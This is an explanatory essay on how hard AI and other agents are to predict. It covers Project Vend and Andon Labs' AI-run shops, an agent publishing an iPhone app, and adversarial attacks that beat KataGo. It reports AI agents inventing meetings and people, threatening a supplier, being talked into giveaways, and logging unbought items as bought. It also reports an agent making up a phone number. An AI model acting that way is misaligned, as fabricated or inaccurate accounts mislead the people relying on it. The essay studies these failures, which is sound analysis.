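On 31 March 2025 Claudius described a conversation about restocking with someone called Sarah at Andon Labs, where no such person worked. When a real employee pointed this out, Claudius threatened to find another restocking service. That night it claimed to have signed its contract in person at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the home of the family in *The Simpsons*. The next morning it told customers it would deliver their orders itself, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When staff objected that a language model can't wear clothes,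 it tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security team.

Claudius then noticed that it was April Fool's Day. Its notes described a meeting that never took place, in which the security team told it that someone had, as a joke, modified it to believe it was a person. It repeated this story to the staff and went back to running the shop.

Anthropic had the model and its notes, but still doesn't know what triggered the episode or how Claudius recovered. The set-up was slightly deceptive, since the developers had told Claudius it was using email when it was using Slack, but nobody has shown that this was the cause. Biologists could at least explain the cane toad surprise afterwards.

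### Which repairs worked

Anthropic predicted that better tools, firmer instructions and more capable models would fix or reduce many of the faults. Its second report, also titled *Project Vend* (2025), describes the results of trying these changes, using Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5.

| Problem in the first run | What the developers changed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Prices below cost | Claudius could always see what its stock had cost, and had to research prices and delivery times before making an offer | Few weeks still made a loss |
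| Too many discounts and gifts | A second agent acted as chief executive; instructions became firmer | Discounts fell by about 80 per cent and gifts by half, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled |
| Giving in to persuasion | No new defences against manipulation | Customers found new tricks |

The prediction was broadly right. The shop began to make money, and Claudius opened branches in New York and London. IntuitionLabs' *Andon Labs' Project Vend* (2026) points out that the developers introduced several changes together, which makes it harder to tell which helped most. The customers, Anthropic's staff, had also begun to tire of asking for discounts, so the number of discounts might have fallen even with the original agent.

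The chief executive, Seymour Cash, probably contributed little to the improvement. It refused more than a hundred of Claudius's requests to treat customers leniently, but approved about eight times as many. Some mornings the developers found that the two agents had exchanged messages all night, digressing about "eternal transcendence". Both ran on the same model, so Cash tended to miss the same things as Claudius.

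New problems also appeared. An engineer proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, and both agents were ready to go ahead until another employee told them that a 1958 American law bans such contracts for onions. When someone reported shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire that person as a guard for $10 an hour. It had no authority to hire anyone, and the wage was below California's minimum. During a vote on what to name the chief executive, staff manipulated Claudius into announcing that an employee called Mihir had won the job.

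Although nobody studying the first month would have predicted the onion contract, they could reasonably have predicted that people would keep talking Claudius into bad deals, because the developers had added no defence against it.

Anthropic then let reporters at the Wall Street Journal try both the original and the improved set-up. The reporters persuaded the agent to give away snacks and a PlayStation 5, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *Andon Market opens in San Francisco*. By then Anthropic's own staff had largely stopped trying to trick the agent, so its steadier profits in the office were weak evidence of how it would perform with newcomers.

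### Larger shops

The office machine kept running, and *What happens when AI runs a store* (Sources) reports similar machines at OpenAI and xAI. In June 2026 Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, said he didn't think people could do much better than the machine at Anthropic (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*). Petersson has an obvious interest in saying so, but he also said the agents do best when the business is simple.

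A test at *Fortune* magazine supports that second remark. About 25 journalists asked an Andon agent called Vendo to buy supplies for a conference. It refused to buy firearms and rejected a forged letter of approval. But when dozens of requests came in together, it lost track of several orders and recorded some items as bought when they weren't. It ordered everything the night before the conference, and the supplies arrived barely in time. Someone who predicted that they would arrive would have been right without foreseeing how close the agent came to failing.

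In April 2026 Andon Labs opened Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco run by an agent called Luna, which uses Claude Sonnet 4.6. Luna had $100,000 to spend, and two human employees handled the physical work. Soon after the opening, KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reported that Luna predicted a profit within three months and that the founders thought that unlikely. The founders were right, as the shop still had no profit in August (Stan, 2026, *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*). By September the $100,000 had shrunk to $60,000, according to an SFGate article quoted in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

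Luna's figures may explain some of its optimism. It calculated that the shop needed to earn about $500 a day to break even, according to bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*. The rent is $7,500 a month, or about $250 a day. One shop assistant working eight hours at $22 to $24 an hour costs another $176 to $192. That leaves $58 to $74 a day for everything else, including the goods and the cost of running the model. If the $500 refers to sales, the estimate was far too low.

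The founders forecast only the outcome, not the individual mistakes, which were much stranger. Luna ordered 1,000 disposable toilet-seat covers for the staff toilet and then put them on sale, and its scheduling errors closed the shop for several days, according to Spider's Web's *Jedyny taki sklep na świecie. Żabka Nano przy tym się chowa* (2026). In photographs of the floor, Luna repeatedly mistook an electrical cover for a loose coaster, and it asked an employee to pick it up.

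Luna also wrote an attendance policy and then lost track of it. One employee arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts, and for months Luna gave warnings and arranged extra training. It recommended dismissal only after Andon Labs told it to search its memory for its own rules. Petersson said that a human manager would probably have fired the employee much sooner.

Models other than Claude have placed odd orders too. Andon Labs also opened a café in Stockholm, where an agent called Mona at first used Google's Gemini. According to Andon Labs, Mona ordered 120 eggs although the café had no stove, and 22.5 kilograms of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches (quoted in Willison, 2026, *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*).

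Mona later moved to an OpenAI model. Kenh14's *Giao quán cà phê cho "sếp AI"* (2026) reports that by November the display case was almost empty because Mona had stopped ordering pastries and fresh food to avoid waste, and that customers who wanted lunch were walking out. Kenh14 dates the café's launch to June, two months later than other reports do, so its other details may be unreliable too. If the account is right, Mona reduced waste but hurt the business, much like the evolved programs that gamed their scores.

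### What the simulation left out

Before the office shop, Andon Labs built Vending-Bench, a test in which a language model runs a simulated vending-machine business. IntuitionLabs reports that some models build up substantial net worth over a simulated year. That result suggested a model could manage stock and money over a long period, and the second phase of Project Vend broadly confirmed this.

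But a simulated shop, like a simulated circuit, is limited by what its designers think to include. A simulated circuit could never have produced Layzell's radio, and the designers of a simulated shop are unlikely to include a craze for tungsten cubes, a disputed vote or an offer to trade onion futures. Anthropic concluded that simulations "only get you so far", and gave this as one reason for opening a real shop.

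Researchers can make tests less tidy by adding vague requests or misleading details, as *AgentGym2* (Xi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) did in some of its 437 tasks for agents. GPT-5, since superseded, solved about 46 per cent of the 437. But each task still had one short correct answer, and none involved customers who kept asking for a discount.

### How errors build up over a long run

A long run is harder to forecast than a single reply because the agent's earlier actions become part of the input for its later ones. Claudius recorded its imaginary meeting with the security team in its notes as fact. Luna's lost policy, by contrast, could not influence its decisions because Luna didn't look it up. Small mistakes of either kind can last for months if nobody notices them.

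The usual way to estimate the effect of length is to multiply probabilities. Suppose an agent performs each step correctly 99 per cent of the time, and a single mistake ruins the task. If the steps are independent, its chance of completing a hundred of them is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37,

or 37 per cent. Its chance of completing a thousand is about 1 in 23,000. To have a 90 per cent chance of completing a hundred steps, it could make only one mistake in about 950.

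Real steps are not independent, so this estimate can be badly wrong. It is too pessimistic if the agent or its supervisors correct mistakes. If they catch nine in ten mistakes before any harm results, only 0.1 per cent of steps contain an uncorrected mistake, and the chance of getting through a hundred steps rises to about 90 per cent.

Mistakes also come in clusters, because one leads to another. Suppose a chain of ten mistakes starts about every thousand steps. The agent still gets about 99 per cent of its steps right, but about 90 per cent of hundred-step runs contain no mistakes, while the others may contain as many as ten. A forecaster who knows only the reliability per step can't tell whether 37 or 90 per cent of runs will be flawless.

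The estimate is too optimistic when people look for weaknesses. Suppose one wording in a hundred persuades the agent to give something away. Once a customer finds that wording, they can reuse it and tell their colleagues, so the agent will fail far more often than once in a hundred requests. Claudius's customers began trying to make it misbehave as soon as they could talk to it, whereas the roads Waymo's cars drove on weren't designed to trick them.

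### Publishing an app

In *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) classify Project Vend as an open-world evaluation. Such evaluations give an agent a few long, messy tasks, usually in a real setting. People may help the agent past obstacles unrelated to the ability being tested, and researchers study its logs closely instead of relying on a single score.

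Kapoor and colleagues argue that ordinary benchmarks can overstate or understate what an agent can do. Developers can train a model for any task precise enough to mark automatically, so a high score may not carry over to real work. An agent may also fail a benchmark because of a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to keep programs out, even though it could have done everything else. Open-world evaluations can show earlier what agents may soon be doing widely, which gives companies and governments time to prepare.

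To try the approach, the team asked an agent based on Claude Opus 4.6 to build a simple iPhone app and publish it in the App Store. They were less interested in the programming than in the paperwork, such as security certificates, a privacy policy and Apple's forms. In about 45 minutes the agent built a breathing-exercise app, completed the forms and submitted it. Apple approved the app ten days later, although a sound switch did nothing and a screenshot had formatting errors.

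People stepped in five times, four of them because of Apple's rules or a software crash. The fifth was avoidable. The agent asked for help because it couldn't find login details that the team had already given it, then found another way to continue.

When Apple's form required a phone number, however, the agent made one up instead of asking, using a number reserved for fiction. Kapoor and colleagues note that it is hard to predict when such an agent will ask for help and when it will invent something. They had told the agent they would judge it on avoidable requests for help, which may have encouraged it to invent the number.

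The agent also found an unexpected way to save money. Building and submitting the app cost $25, but checking whether Apple had decided cost about $975. Partway through the wait, the agent, without prompting, handed the checks to subsidiary agents and began keeping shorter notes, which cut the running cost from $35 an hour to $3. At the original rate, ten days of checking would have cost $8,400. Someone who knew only that Apple had approved the app would not have known about the invented number or the saving.

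A single success is strong evidence that an agent can do something, but weak evidence of how often it will. An agent that succeeds only 5 per cent of the time could still succeed on the one attempt observed. Kapoor and colleagues therefore warn against using such tests to rank models or to estimate their everyday reliability. They add that readers of very long logs can miss important behaviour, and that human help makes it harder to tell how much the agent did alone.

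Often the only account of a test comes from the people who ran it, as with Anthropic's office shop. Kapoor and colleagues released their full logs so that others could check their claims, but nobody can repeat the test under quite the same conditions. For example, an agent that attempts the task next year may find those logs online.

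## What the cases share and where they differ

The table compares the office shop with the earlier cases on the points that most affect forecasting. Its last column lists what people forecast correctly or could have forecast correctly from the facts available.

| Case | Did people know how the agent works? | Did they know its surroundings? | Did agents react to one another? | Did the agent change? | What people could forecast |
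|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Langton's ant | Fully | Fully | No, there is only one | No | Acts, by running it; one outcome, by proof |
| Nematode worm | Partly | Yes, a bare plate | Not studied | Hardly, in 35 minutes | Acts, for a few seconds; how often it adopts each posture |
| Cane toads | Partly | Partly | Yes, with predators, prey and other toads | Yes, over generations | Some outcomes; how often such releases work |
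| Booksellers' programs | Each seller knew one program | No | Yes | No | Acts, once Eisen had both rules |
| Flash Crash programs | Each firm knew its own | No | Yes | Mostly not | How fast traders usually respond to prices, but not the crash |
| Driverless taxis | Largely | No | Yes, in traffic and in the queue for help | With each software update | The crash rate |
| Evolved designs | They knew the search, but not what it would produce | Not entirely | Rarely | Yes, by design | Sometimes that scores would rise, but not how |
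| Chat models | They could run the model but not fully explain it | They had a sample of past conversations | Yes, with users | Little between releases | Many rates, typically within a factor of 1.5 |
| Shops run by a model | They could run the model but not fully explain it | No | Yes, with customers and staff | Its notes grew | Some outcomes |

People could forecast individual acts in only three of the nine cases, and for the worm only a few seconds ahead. In all three, someone had the agent's rule or a long record of its behaviour, and knew what it was reacting to. Forecasts of rates did better, and worked when people had counted many past occasions and the new ones were similar.

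Understanding how an agent works mattered less for predicting its behaviour than one might expect. OpenAI forecast many of GPT-5.4's rates of misbehaviour fairly well, although nobody can fully explain how the model produces a reply. Waymo's engineers built their own software but did not foresee what it would do behind a stopped school bus.

### What the failed forecasts lacked

A forecaster may not know enough about the agent, its surroundings, or how the two change each other. She may also have all the facts but not enough time to work out what follows from them. A more intelligent forecaster would overcome some of these problems but not others.

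More careful thinking helps most when people already have the facts. A newspaper had reported that greyback beetles spend little time on the ground, and GenProg's users had written the test that an empty list would pass. A more careful thinker could have foreseen both failures without new information.

The school-bus fault is a harder example of the same kind because it arose from two rules and a change to a third part of the software. A program with 1,000 parts has 499,500 pairs and about 166 million groups of three that might interact badly. Engineers could know every part and still not have time to check every combination.

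Nobody knows a shortcut for predicting Langton's ant in its disordered phase, so even a more intelligent forecaster might have to run it step by step. But she might find a less detailed question that has a shortcut. In *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, Israeli and Goldenfeld found less detailed versions of 240 of the 256 elementary cellular automata. One automaton produces patterns that look random, but its behavior becomes simple when each block of three cells is treated as a single cell that is black only if all three are black.

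The method is less useful than that total suggests. For the one automaton in the set known to be capable of any computation, the only simple version found predicts only that a particular string of five cells will never appear after the start.

If the missing fact is about the surroundings, someone has to go and find it. Nobody could have worked out by reasoning alone where a road crew put its cones overnight or what multiplier a rival bookseller was using. A smarter forecaster would have better ideas about what to look for, but would still need to collect the information.

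The same is largely true of facts about the agent. Biologists had to measure the signals that bypass the worm's wiring, because the diagram gave no sign of them. An agent's exact state is a special problem, since nobody can measure it perfectly. Heninger (2023) calculates that uncertainty about a pinball's position grows about fivefold each time the ball hits a disk. After 12 bounces, an error the width of an atom has grown by a factor of

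5¹² ≈ 240 million,

which makes it about 2.4 centimetres, roughly the size of the disks.

A cleverer forecaster might still notice patterns in a chaotic system's average behaviour that people have missed. But Heninger and Johnson (2023) point out in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* that in some chaotic systems the averages also shift unpredictably, so even a forecast of rates may fail.

### Agents that learn from one another

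When agents alter one another's behaviour, how hard they are to predict depends partly on whether they learn. The booksellers' programs did not learn, so anyone who knew both rules could predict the next price by multiplication. *Complex dynamics in learning complicated games* (Galla and Farmer, 2011) studied what happens when both sides learn.

They simulated two players, Alice and Bob, who repeatedly play a game with 50 possible moves and randomly chosen payoffs. Each player keeps a running score for every move and updates it by the rule

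new score = (1 − α) × old score + the move's average payoff against the opponent's current mix of moves.

The number α sets how quickly the players forget. Both players then choose their higher-scoring moves more often. Once the payoffs are fixed, nothing in the process is random.

If one player's gain is the other's loss and both quickly forget past play, each usually settles on a fixed mix of moves. Under a wide range of other conditions, they never settle, because each keeps adjusting to the other. Their mixes of moves can then change chaotically in so many dimensions that the changes look like noise.

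Forecasts of the worm relied on near-repeats of its state, which took seven numbers to describe. Alice and Bob's state takes 98 numbers, and when their play varies in many of those dimensions, near-repeats are too rare for this method to work with any reasonable amount of data. Galla and Farmer therefore conjecture that, for some games, no way of learning from past play would do any better.

Games become harder to predict as the number of players grows. Sanders, Galla and Farmer (2016), in *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players*, calculated that for games with many possible moves, the range of conditions under which play settles shrinks towards zero as players are added.

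These results concern randomly generated games, and the conjecture is unproven, so they are only suggestive about real markets. A coarser forecast is still possible, because Galla and Farmer can usually predict whether play will settle if they know how far the players' interests conflict and how quickly the players forget.

### How far behaviour in one place fixes behaviour in another

Forecasts of an agent in new surroundings usually rely on what people have seen it do elsewhere. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, asked how much an observer could conclude from such a record with unlimited data and perfect reasoning. Their main result rests on four assumptions:

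- The agent acts as though it has an internal model of what causes what.
- In the environment where people observed it, the model gives the right probabilities for the results of every choice. Bellot and colleagues call this "grounding".
- The agent makes whichever choice its model expects to score best.
- The observer can see the score and the results of every choice, but not the agent's internal model.

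Real agents are rarely so competent or so well observed, so these assumptions make prediction easier than it usually is.

In the paper's example, a medical AI chooses between treatments 0 and 1 so that as many patients as possible recover. Blood pressure also affects recovery, and 40 per cent of patients have good blood pressure. Doctors now want to use the AI for patients who take a second drug that gives all of them good blood pressure.

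The table shows two internal models the AI might have. There are five equally common types of patient, but the observer can't tell which type a patient is.

| Patient type | Blood pressure without the second drug | Treatment that works without the drug (both models) | Treatment that works with the drug, model A | Treatment that works with the drug, model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | good | 1 only | 1 only | 1 only |
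| 2 | poor | 1 only | neither | 0 only |
| 3 | poor | 0 only | 1 only | 0 only |
| 4 | good | both | both | both |
| 5 | poor | neither | 1 only | 0 only |

Without the second drug, models A and B make the same predictions for every patient, so we can't tell from any observation which one the AI has. With the drug, an AI with model A expects a recovery rate of 0.8 from treatment 1 and 0.2 from treatment 0, so it chooses treatment 1. An AI with model B expects 0.4 from treatment 1 and 0.8 from treatment 0, so it chooses treatment 0.

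The models still make the same predictions for patients of types 1 and 4, whose blood pressure was already good, but different ones for the other 60 per cent of patients, whom nobody has seen with good blood pressure.

Among the patients with good blood pressure, treatment 1 works for types 1 and 4, and treatment 0 only for type 4. Treatment 1 therefore leads by one type, or 0.2 of all patients. In the worst case for treatment 1, it fails for all of the unseen 0.6 and treatment 0 works for all of them. Its lead then becomes

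0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4.

In the best case it is 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8. Since the range includes both positive and negative values, the observer can't rule out either treatment.

In this example, the observer can rule out a choice only if another choice beats it in the cases already seen in the new state, and the lead, as a share of all cases, exceeds the share never seen in that state. Bellot and colleagues prove a general version that also covers agents with other information about each case. Whenever their condition fails, two models can fit all the observations but lead to different choices.

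This is why an AI is easier to predict in familiar situations. Suppose 90 per cent of patients already had good blood pressure, and treatment 1 had the same lead of 0.2. The unseen 10 per cent could reduce the lead to 0.1 but not reverse it, so the observer could be sure the AI would choose treatment 1.

Watching the AI in several environments also narrows the range. But if the observer knows that something about blood pressure will change but not how, no record of past behaviour can rule anything out. Relaxing the assumptions widens the range. For example, if the AI's probabilities can be slightly wrong, by up to 0.1 on a standard measure, treatment 1's worst case falls from −0.4 to about −0.55.

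A cleverer observer would face the same limit, because models A and B fit the evidence equally well. The limit rules out certainty, but people often act without it. A doctor who understood the second drug might find model A much more plausible and bet on treatment 1. She could also describe a patient on the drug to the AI and see what it recommends, which the observer in the theorem can't do.

The limit also doesn't depend on the AI being smarter than the people watching it. A narrow agent may even give an observer less information to predict from than a versatile one. Richens, Everitt and Abel (2025) prove in *General agents need world models* that any agent able to achieve a wide range of multi-step goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment, and that an observer can extract this model from the agent's policy (its full rule for choosing actions).

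This guarantee does not hold for an agent that does not perform reliably across these goals. According to *World Models in Pieces* (2026), an observer may then recover a model that explains the agent's behaviour but is wrong about how the agent's environment works. *Math for AI safety* (2026) gives the thermostat as a simple example of a system that achieves its goal only while the mechanisms around it stay the same.

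### The objection that the cases were picked for surprise

Many of these cases are well known because they surprised people. Lehman and colleagues asked researchers for surprising stories, and newspapers report the taxi that enters a closed lane rather than the thousands that stay out. OpenAI's post *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how a model built for long tasks failed in ways the company's existing tests had not captured. If the model had behaved as expected, OpenAI would have had less reason to write about it.

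The objection is right that these cases can't show how often less intelligent systems are hard to predict. Someone who collects surprises could report the same ten cases whether ten or 500 out of 1,000 simple systems had surprised their makers.

The cases can still show that less intelligent systems are sometimes hard to predict, and one clear case is enough to refute the assumption that they never are. The explanations also hold, since the booksellers' rules would have driven prices up whether or not anyone had noticed and written about it.

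Selection bias is a bigger problem for the idea that open environments cause the surprises, because the cases include only systems that surprised people. Nearly all of these systems may have worked in open environments simply because nearly all systems do. To test the idea, we also need to look at simple systems that rarely surprise anyone.

### Predictable systems and closed surroundings

A lift in a ten-storey building has ten buttons inside and 18 on the landings. Each is either lit or unlit, which gives 2²⁸, or about 268 million, combinations. Nobody needs to list them, because the lift follows the same rule in every case. It keeps going in the same direction while there are calls ahead, then turns round.

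The lift responds only to its buttons and a few sensors, such as the one that keeps the doors from closing on someone, whatever else is happening in the lobby. We can't say where it will be at noon tomorrow, because that depends on who presses which buttons, but we know what it will do next for any combination of buttons.

An assembly-line robot has even simpler surroundings, because the same part arrives in the same position each time and a fence keeps people out. Landgrebe and Smith (2021), in *An argument for the impossibility of machine intelligence*, reserve the word "agent" for machines that act in open environments, so they don't count such a robot as an agent, or the driverless trains that run between airport terminals.

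The airport train and the driverless taxi both carry passengers without a driver, but the train runs on a track that other traffic can't enter, so it will never meet a school bus or a police officer directing traffic.

Landgrebe and Smith also make the much more contentious claim that nobody can build a machine even as intelligent as an insect. One of their examples was a driverless car in downtown San Francisco, where they thought engineers could not gather adequate training data. Waymo's taxis now carry passengers there, and their low rate of injury crashes shows that an open environment doesn't rule out good average performance.

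Noughts and crosses is closed and small. Galla and Farmer say it has 765 possible positions and 26,830 distinct sequences of moves. If both players play perfectly, a spectator can be certain of a draw but not of the moves, since a perfect player can open on any square and still draw.

Chess is just as closed, but it has about 10⁴⁷ positions, and nobody knows how a perfect game would end. Langton's ant, the worm on its plate, and Alice and Bob's game also had closed environments. Closing an environment rules out unlisted situations, but it does not prevent chaos or shorten a long calculation.

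People often make machines predictable by controlling their surroundings. In robotics, an envelope is the space a robot can reach. Floridi (2013) uses the term more broadly and gives the dishwasher as an example of a robot with its own envelope. A machine washing dishes at an ordinary sink would have to cope with whatever people left there, but a dishwasher's racks hold the plates where the water will reach them.

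Active control can also replace prediction. A double pendulum (one pendulum hanging from another) can swing chaotically, but *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* points out that vibrating it fast enough forces it into a predictable upright position. California's freeway ban and the stock exchanges' price limits are similar restrictions. A taxi confined to its own track would be as predictable as an airport train, but it couldn't take passengers to their doors.

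These examples support the idea that open environments make simple systems harder to predict. However, they were also hand-picked, this time for being predictable.

### What an unbiased sample would need

A fair test would start with a list of systems chosen before anyone knew how they would behave, such as every machine that one regulator approves in a year, or a random sample of them. The list would need to include systems in both closed and open surroundings. For each system, researchers would record a forecast in advance, specifying the act, outcome or rate and what would count as a surprise. They would also record a simple guess from past averages for comparison, and publish every result, including the unsurprising ones.

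The sample would not need to be very large. If 20 of 100 randomly chosen systems surprised their forecasters, the true share would probably be between about 12 and 28 per cent. That range is imprecise, but it would be enough to distinguish a rare problem from a common one.

OpenAI's deployment study meets several of these conditions, though only for one company's chat models. Companies' usual safety tests don't provide an unbiased sample, because they rely on prompts chosen to be difficult, severe or adversarial, as Williams and colleagues note.

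The worldwide counts of biological control cover far more releases, including thousands of unremarkable failures, but they record only outcomes and not forecasts.

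## What follows for more capable AI

Toads, two-line pricing rules and a shopkeeping chatbot can all surprise people, but these cases don't establish that a far more capable system would surprise them more, because capability affects different causes of surprise in different ways. Some surprises were mistakes, as when Luna took an electrical cover for a loose coaster, and a more capable model should make fewer of those. Others, such as Layzell's radio, came from options nobody had considered, and a more capable system can search through more options. Chaos would limit prediction as much as it does now. Whether surprises increase overall depends on which effect is larger, and on whether people want to predict acts, outcomes or rates.

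Yampolskiy offers a rule of thumb that the amount of surprise is proportional to the difference in intelligence between the forecaster and the agent. Taken literally, this means that an agent less intelligent than the forecaster should cause no surprise, which the cases contradict. A gap in intelligence may still be one of several sources of surprise.

### Yampolskiy's proof

His main argument for expecting trouble with stronger systems is a short proof by contradiction:

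1. Suppose a person can accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence, meaning a system smarter than any person.
2. That person could make the same decisions.
3. The person would then be as smart as the superintelligence.
4. By definition nobody is that smart, so nobody can accurately predict its decisions.

The conclusion covers only precise and consistent prediction, so at most it shows that a person will get some of the system's decisions wrong. Someone who correctly predicted 99 decisions in 100 would not refute it, because the system's whole advantage might lie in the remaining one. Many decisions of a very intelligent agent could also be easy to predict. For example, a chess player in check sometimes has only one legal move, and a beginner can be certain that a grandmaster will make it.

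The proof also assumes that anyone who can predict a decision must be able to think of it unaided. But a child with the printed record of a famous game can name every move without being good at chess. Someone with a copy of a chess program can run it to see the next move before the original plays it. Extra time helps too, since an amateur who spends a week on each position might foresee much of what a master plays in a five-minute game.

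The proof works if we assume that the forecaster has no records or copy of the agent and no more time than the agent has. But then it proves little more than its own definition of the agent as a system no person can equal. Developers of AI systems usually have both records and a copy, though OpenAI had them and still misjudged calculator hacking.

*Unpredictability and the Increasing Difficulty of AI Alignment for Increasingly Intelligent AI* gives a version of the argument that doesn't start by assuming superintelligence. An agent needs a good model of its surroundings to act well, so more intelligent agents have better models. To predict such an agent, a forecaster has to capture its model, which gets steadily harder as the model improves and is impossible if the forecaster's own model is worse.

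A less intelligent forecaster might make up for this with a faster or simpler method, but the essay argues that training also pushes agents towards speed and simplicity, and that artificial neural networks are already much faster than people. That is a fair answer about speed, but it doesn't address a forecaster who has a copy of the AI.

An agent with a better model is easier to predict when a question has one right answer and the forecaster can look it up. Anyone with a calculator can predict what a pupil who has mastered long division will write, but a pupil who keeps making mistakes might write almost anything.

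### Chess ratings

According to Arbital, people should become less sure of an agent's exact acts as it becomes more capable, but more sure of their outcome. Chess ratings put numbers on the second half of this claim. The Elo system estimates players' strength from their past results. If one player's rating is d points above the other's, the stronger player's expected score, counting a win as 1 and a draw as a half, is

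E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

For a gap of 800 points, this is 1/(1 + 10⁻²) = 1/1.01, or about 0.99.

| Rating gap | Expected score of the stronger player |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 |
| 200 | 0.76 |
| 400 | 0.91 |
| 800 | 0.99 |

The Elo formula predicts that a player rated 800 points above an opponent will score about 99 points in 100 games, but it does not predict the moves.

However, the formula depends only on the gap between the players' ratings, not on how strong they are. A game between two equally rated champions has the same expected score as one between two equally rated beginners. Greater capability therefore makes the result easier to predict only when the opposition doesn't also improve. If several companies' AI systems competed and were about equally capable, there would be no reason to expect any particular one to win.

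Arbital notes that in very simple games such as noughts and crosses, where people already know the best way to play, a more intelligent player cannot surprise them with a better strategy.

### Knowing the goal, or only the limits

Chess is also easier to forecast because everyone knows the players' goal. The friend who drives a visitor to the airport is predictable for the same reason. But if the friend has misheard which airport, better driving makes the visitor more likely to end up at the wrong one.

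Developers don't write a trained AI system's goal into it directly, so they have to infer what it has learned to pursue. *Unpredictability and the Increasing Difficulty of AI Alignment* argues that they need to infer the goal more accurately as systems become more capable. A weak agent with a slightly wrong goal may never get far enough for the error to matter, but a strong one may pursue that goal so far that the result is worse than doing nothing. On this view, greater capability makes the outcome easier to predict only for someone who knows the goal very well.

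Yampolskiy quotes two writers who think much about a superintelligence would still be predictable. One of them, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, expects it to spread through space in all directions at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. If several superintelligences were competing, he expects economic reasoning to predict some of their behaviour. He also suggests that people could list the values a superintelligence's creators would plausibly give it, and expect the world to settle into whatever state best satisfies one of those values.

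These are forecasts of outcomes, and the one about values assumes that the AI's creators succeed in passing on their values. Specification gaming puts that assumption in doubt, since Layzell and the users of GenProg knew what they wanted and still got something else.

Michael Nielsen, a physicist, makes the more cautious claim that people can at least rule out some possibilities, for example by using the laws of physics. This doesn't require knowing anything about the agent, but it leaves an enormous range of possibilities open, and it can be wrong if the physics is wrong. Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* asks how well people in the 10th century could have set limits on 20th-century technology. Modern physics is much better tested than anything they had, so Nielsen's exclusions deserve more trust than theirs would have, though not complete trust.

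### A Go champion with a predictable weakness

The board game Go is a better test of whether outcomes become more predictable as an agent gets stronger. Players take turns placing stones on a grid and remove a group of their opponent's stones by completely surrounding it. In 2022 the strongest publicly available Go program was KataGo, which had learned mainly by playing against itself. It searches ahead before each move, and its users measure this search in "visits", roughly the number of positions it examines. At 4,096 visits a move, it is already much stronger than the best human players.

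In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an adversary program to beat the Go program KataGo. The adversary played repeatedly against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own side of each game, so it learned to exploit KataGo rather than imitate it. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's neural network to estimate how KataGo would reply. Otherwise, like any player, it could only place stones or pass. Training it took about 14 per cent of the computing used to train KataGo.

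The adversary won 97.3 per cent of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits. More search helped KataGo, but it still lost 72 per cent of 50 games at 10 million visits, which can take over an hour a move on good home hardware.

The adversary that beats the Go program KataGo is itself a poor player that loses to human amateurs. It wins by getting KataGo to build a large ring of stones, which it then surrounds and captures. For most of a typical game, KataGo estimates its own chance of winning at above 99 per cent, and this estimate often collapses only one move before the capture.

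No set of ratings can describe these results. On the Elo scale, a score of 97.3 per cent would put the adversary about 620 points above KataGo. The amateurs who beat the adversary would have to be rated higher still, so they would be expected to score at least 97 per cent against KataGo. Yet an ordinary amateur has almost no chance against KataGo. A single rating predicts results well only if players who beat stronger opponents also beat weaker ones.

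Wang and colleagues picked KataGo because they expected it to be unusually hard to exploit. Many enthusiasts and professionals had used it since 2019, and as far as the researchers know, none had found the weakness.

The result also suggests that a weaker forecaster can sometimes predict a stronger agent. The adversary had far less general skill at Go than KataGo, but it could consult a copy of KataGo to predict its replies well enough to win. One of the researchers, an expert player, then learned the strategy by studying the adversary's games. Without a computer's help, he won more than 90 per cent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server. He also won after giving it nine free stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose.

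*Advanced agent properties* calls an agent efficient if it never makes a mistake that people can predict. KataGo plays better than any person, but anyone who knows about the ring can predict one of its mistakes, so an agent can be superhuman without being efficient.

### Attempts to repair the weakness

From December 2022, KataGo's developer started a small share of the program's practice games, at first 0.08 per cent, from positions containing such rings. The change worked against the original adversary, which lost all 50 games against a May 2023 version using only 32 visits. But when Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further against the repaired program, it won 47 per cent of games with a slightly different ring, even when KataGo used 4,096 visits.

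In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this defence and two others. For one of the others, they put KataGo through nine rounds in which an adversary looked for a winning attack and KataGo then trained against it. For the second, they trained a new Go program with a vision transformer, a different kind of neural network, in case the usual kind was causing the vulnerability. They then trained new adversaries against each program. The 27 per cent figure in the table comes from *Beyond the Board*, a shorter account of the same research.

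| Go program | Visits per move | Games won by an adversary trained against it |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, no defence | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, no defence | 10 million | 72% |
| Practised on rings, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| Practised on rings, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| Practised on rings, December 2023 | 65,536 | 27% |
| Practised on rings, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
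| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The rows can't be used to rank the defences, because some adversaries had much more training than others. The defences did make attacks harder. One new adversary beat the nine-round program in 81 per cent of games at 512 visits but in only 4 per cent at 4,096. Each defence based on extra practice also worked well against the attacks used in that practice. But against each defence, a new adversary still found a ring that worked.

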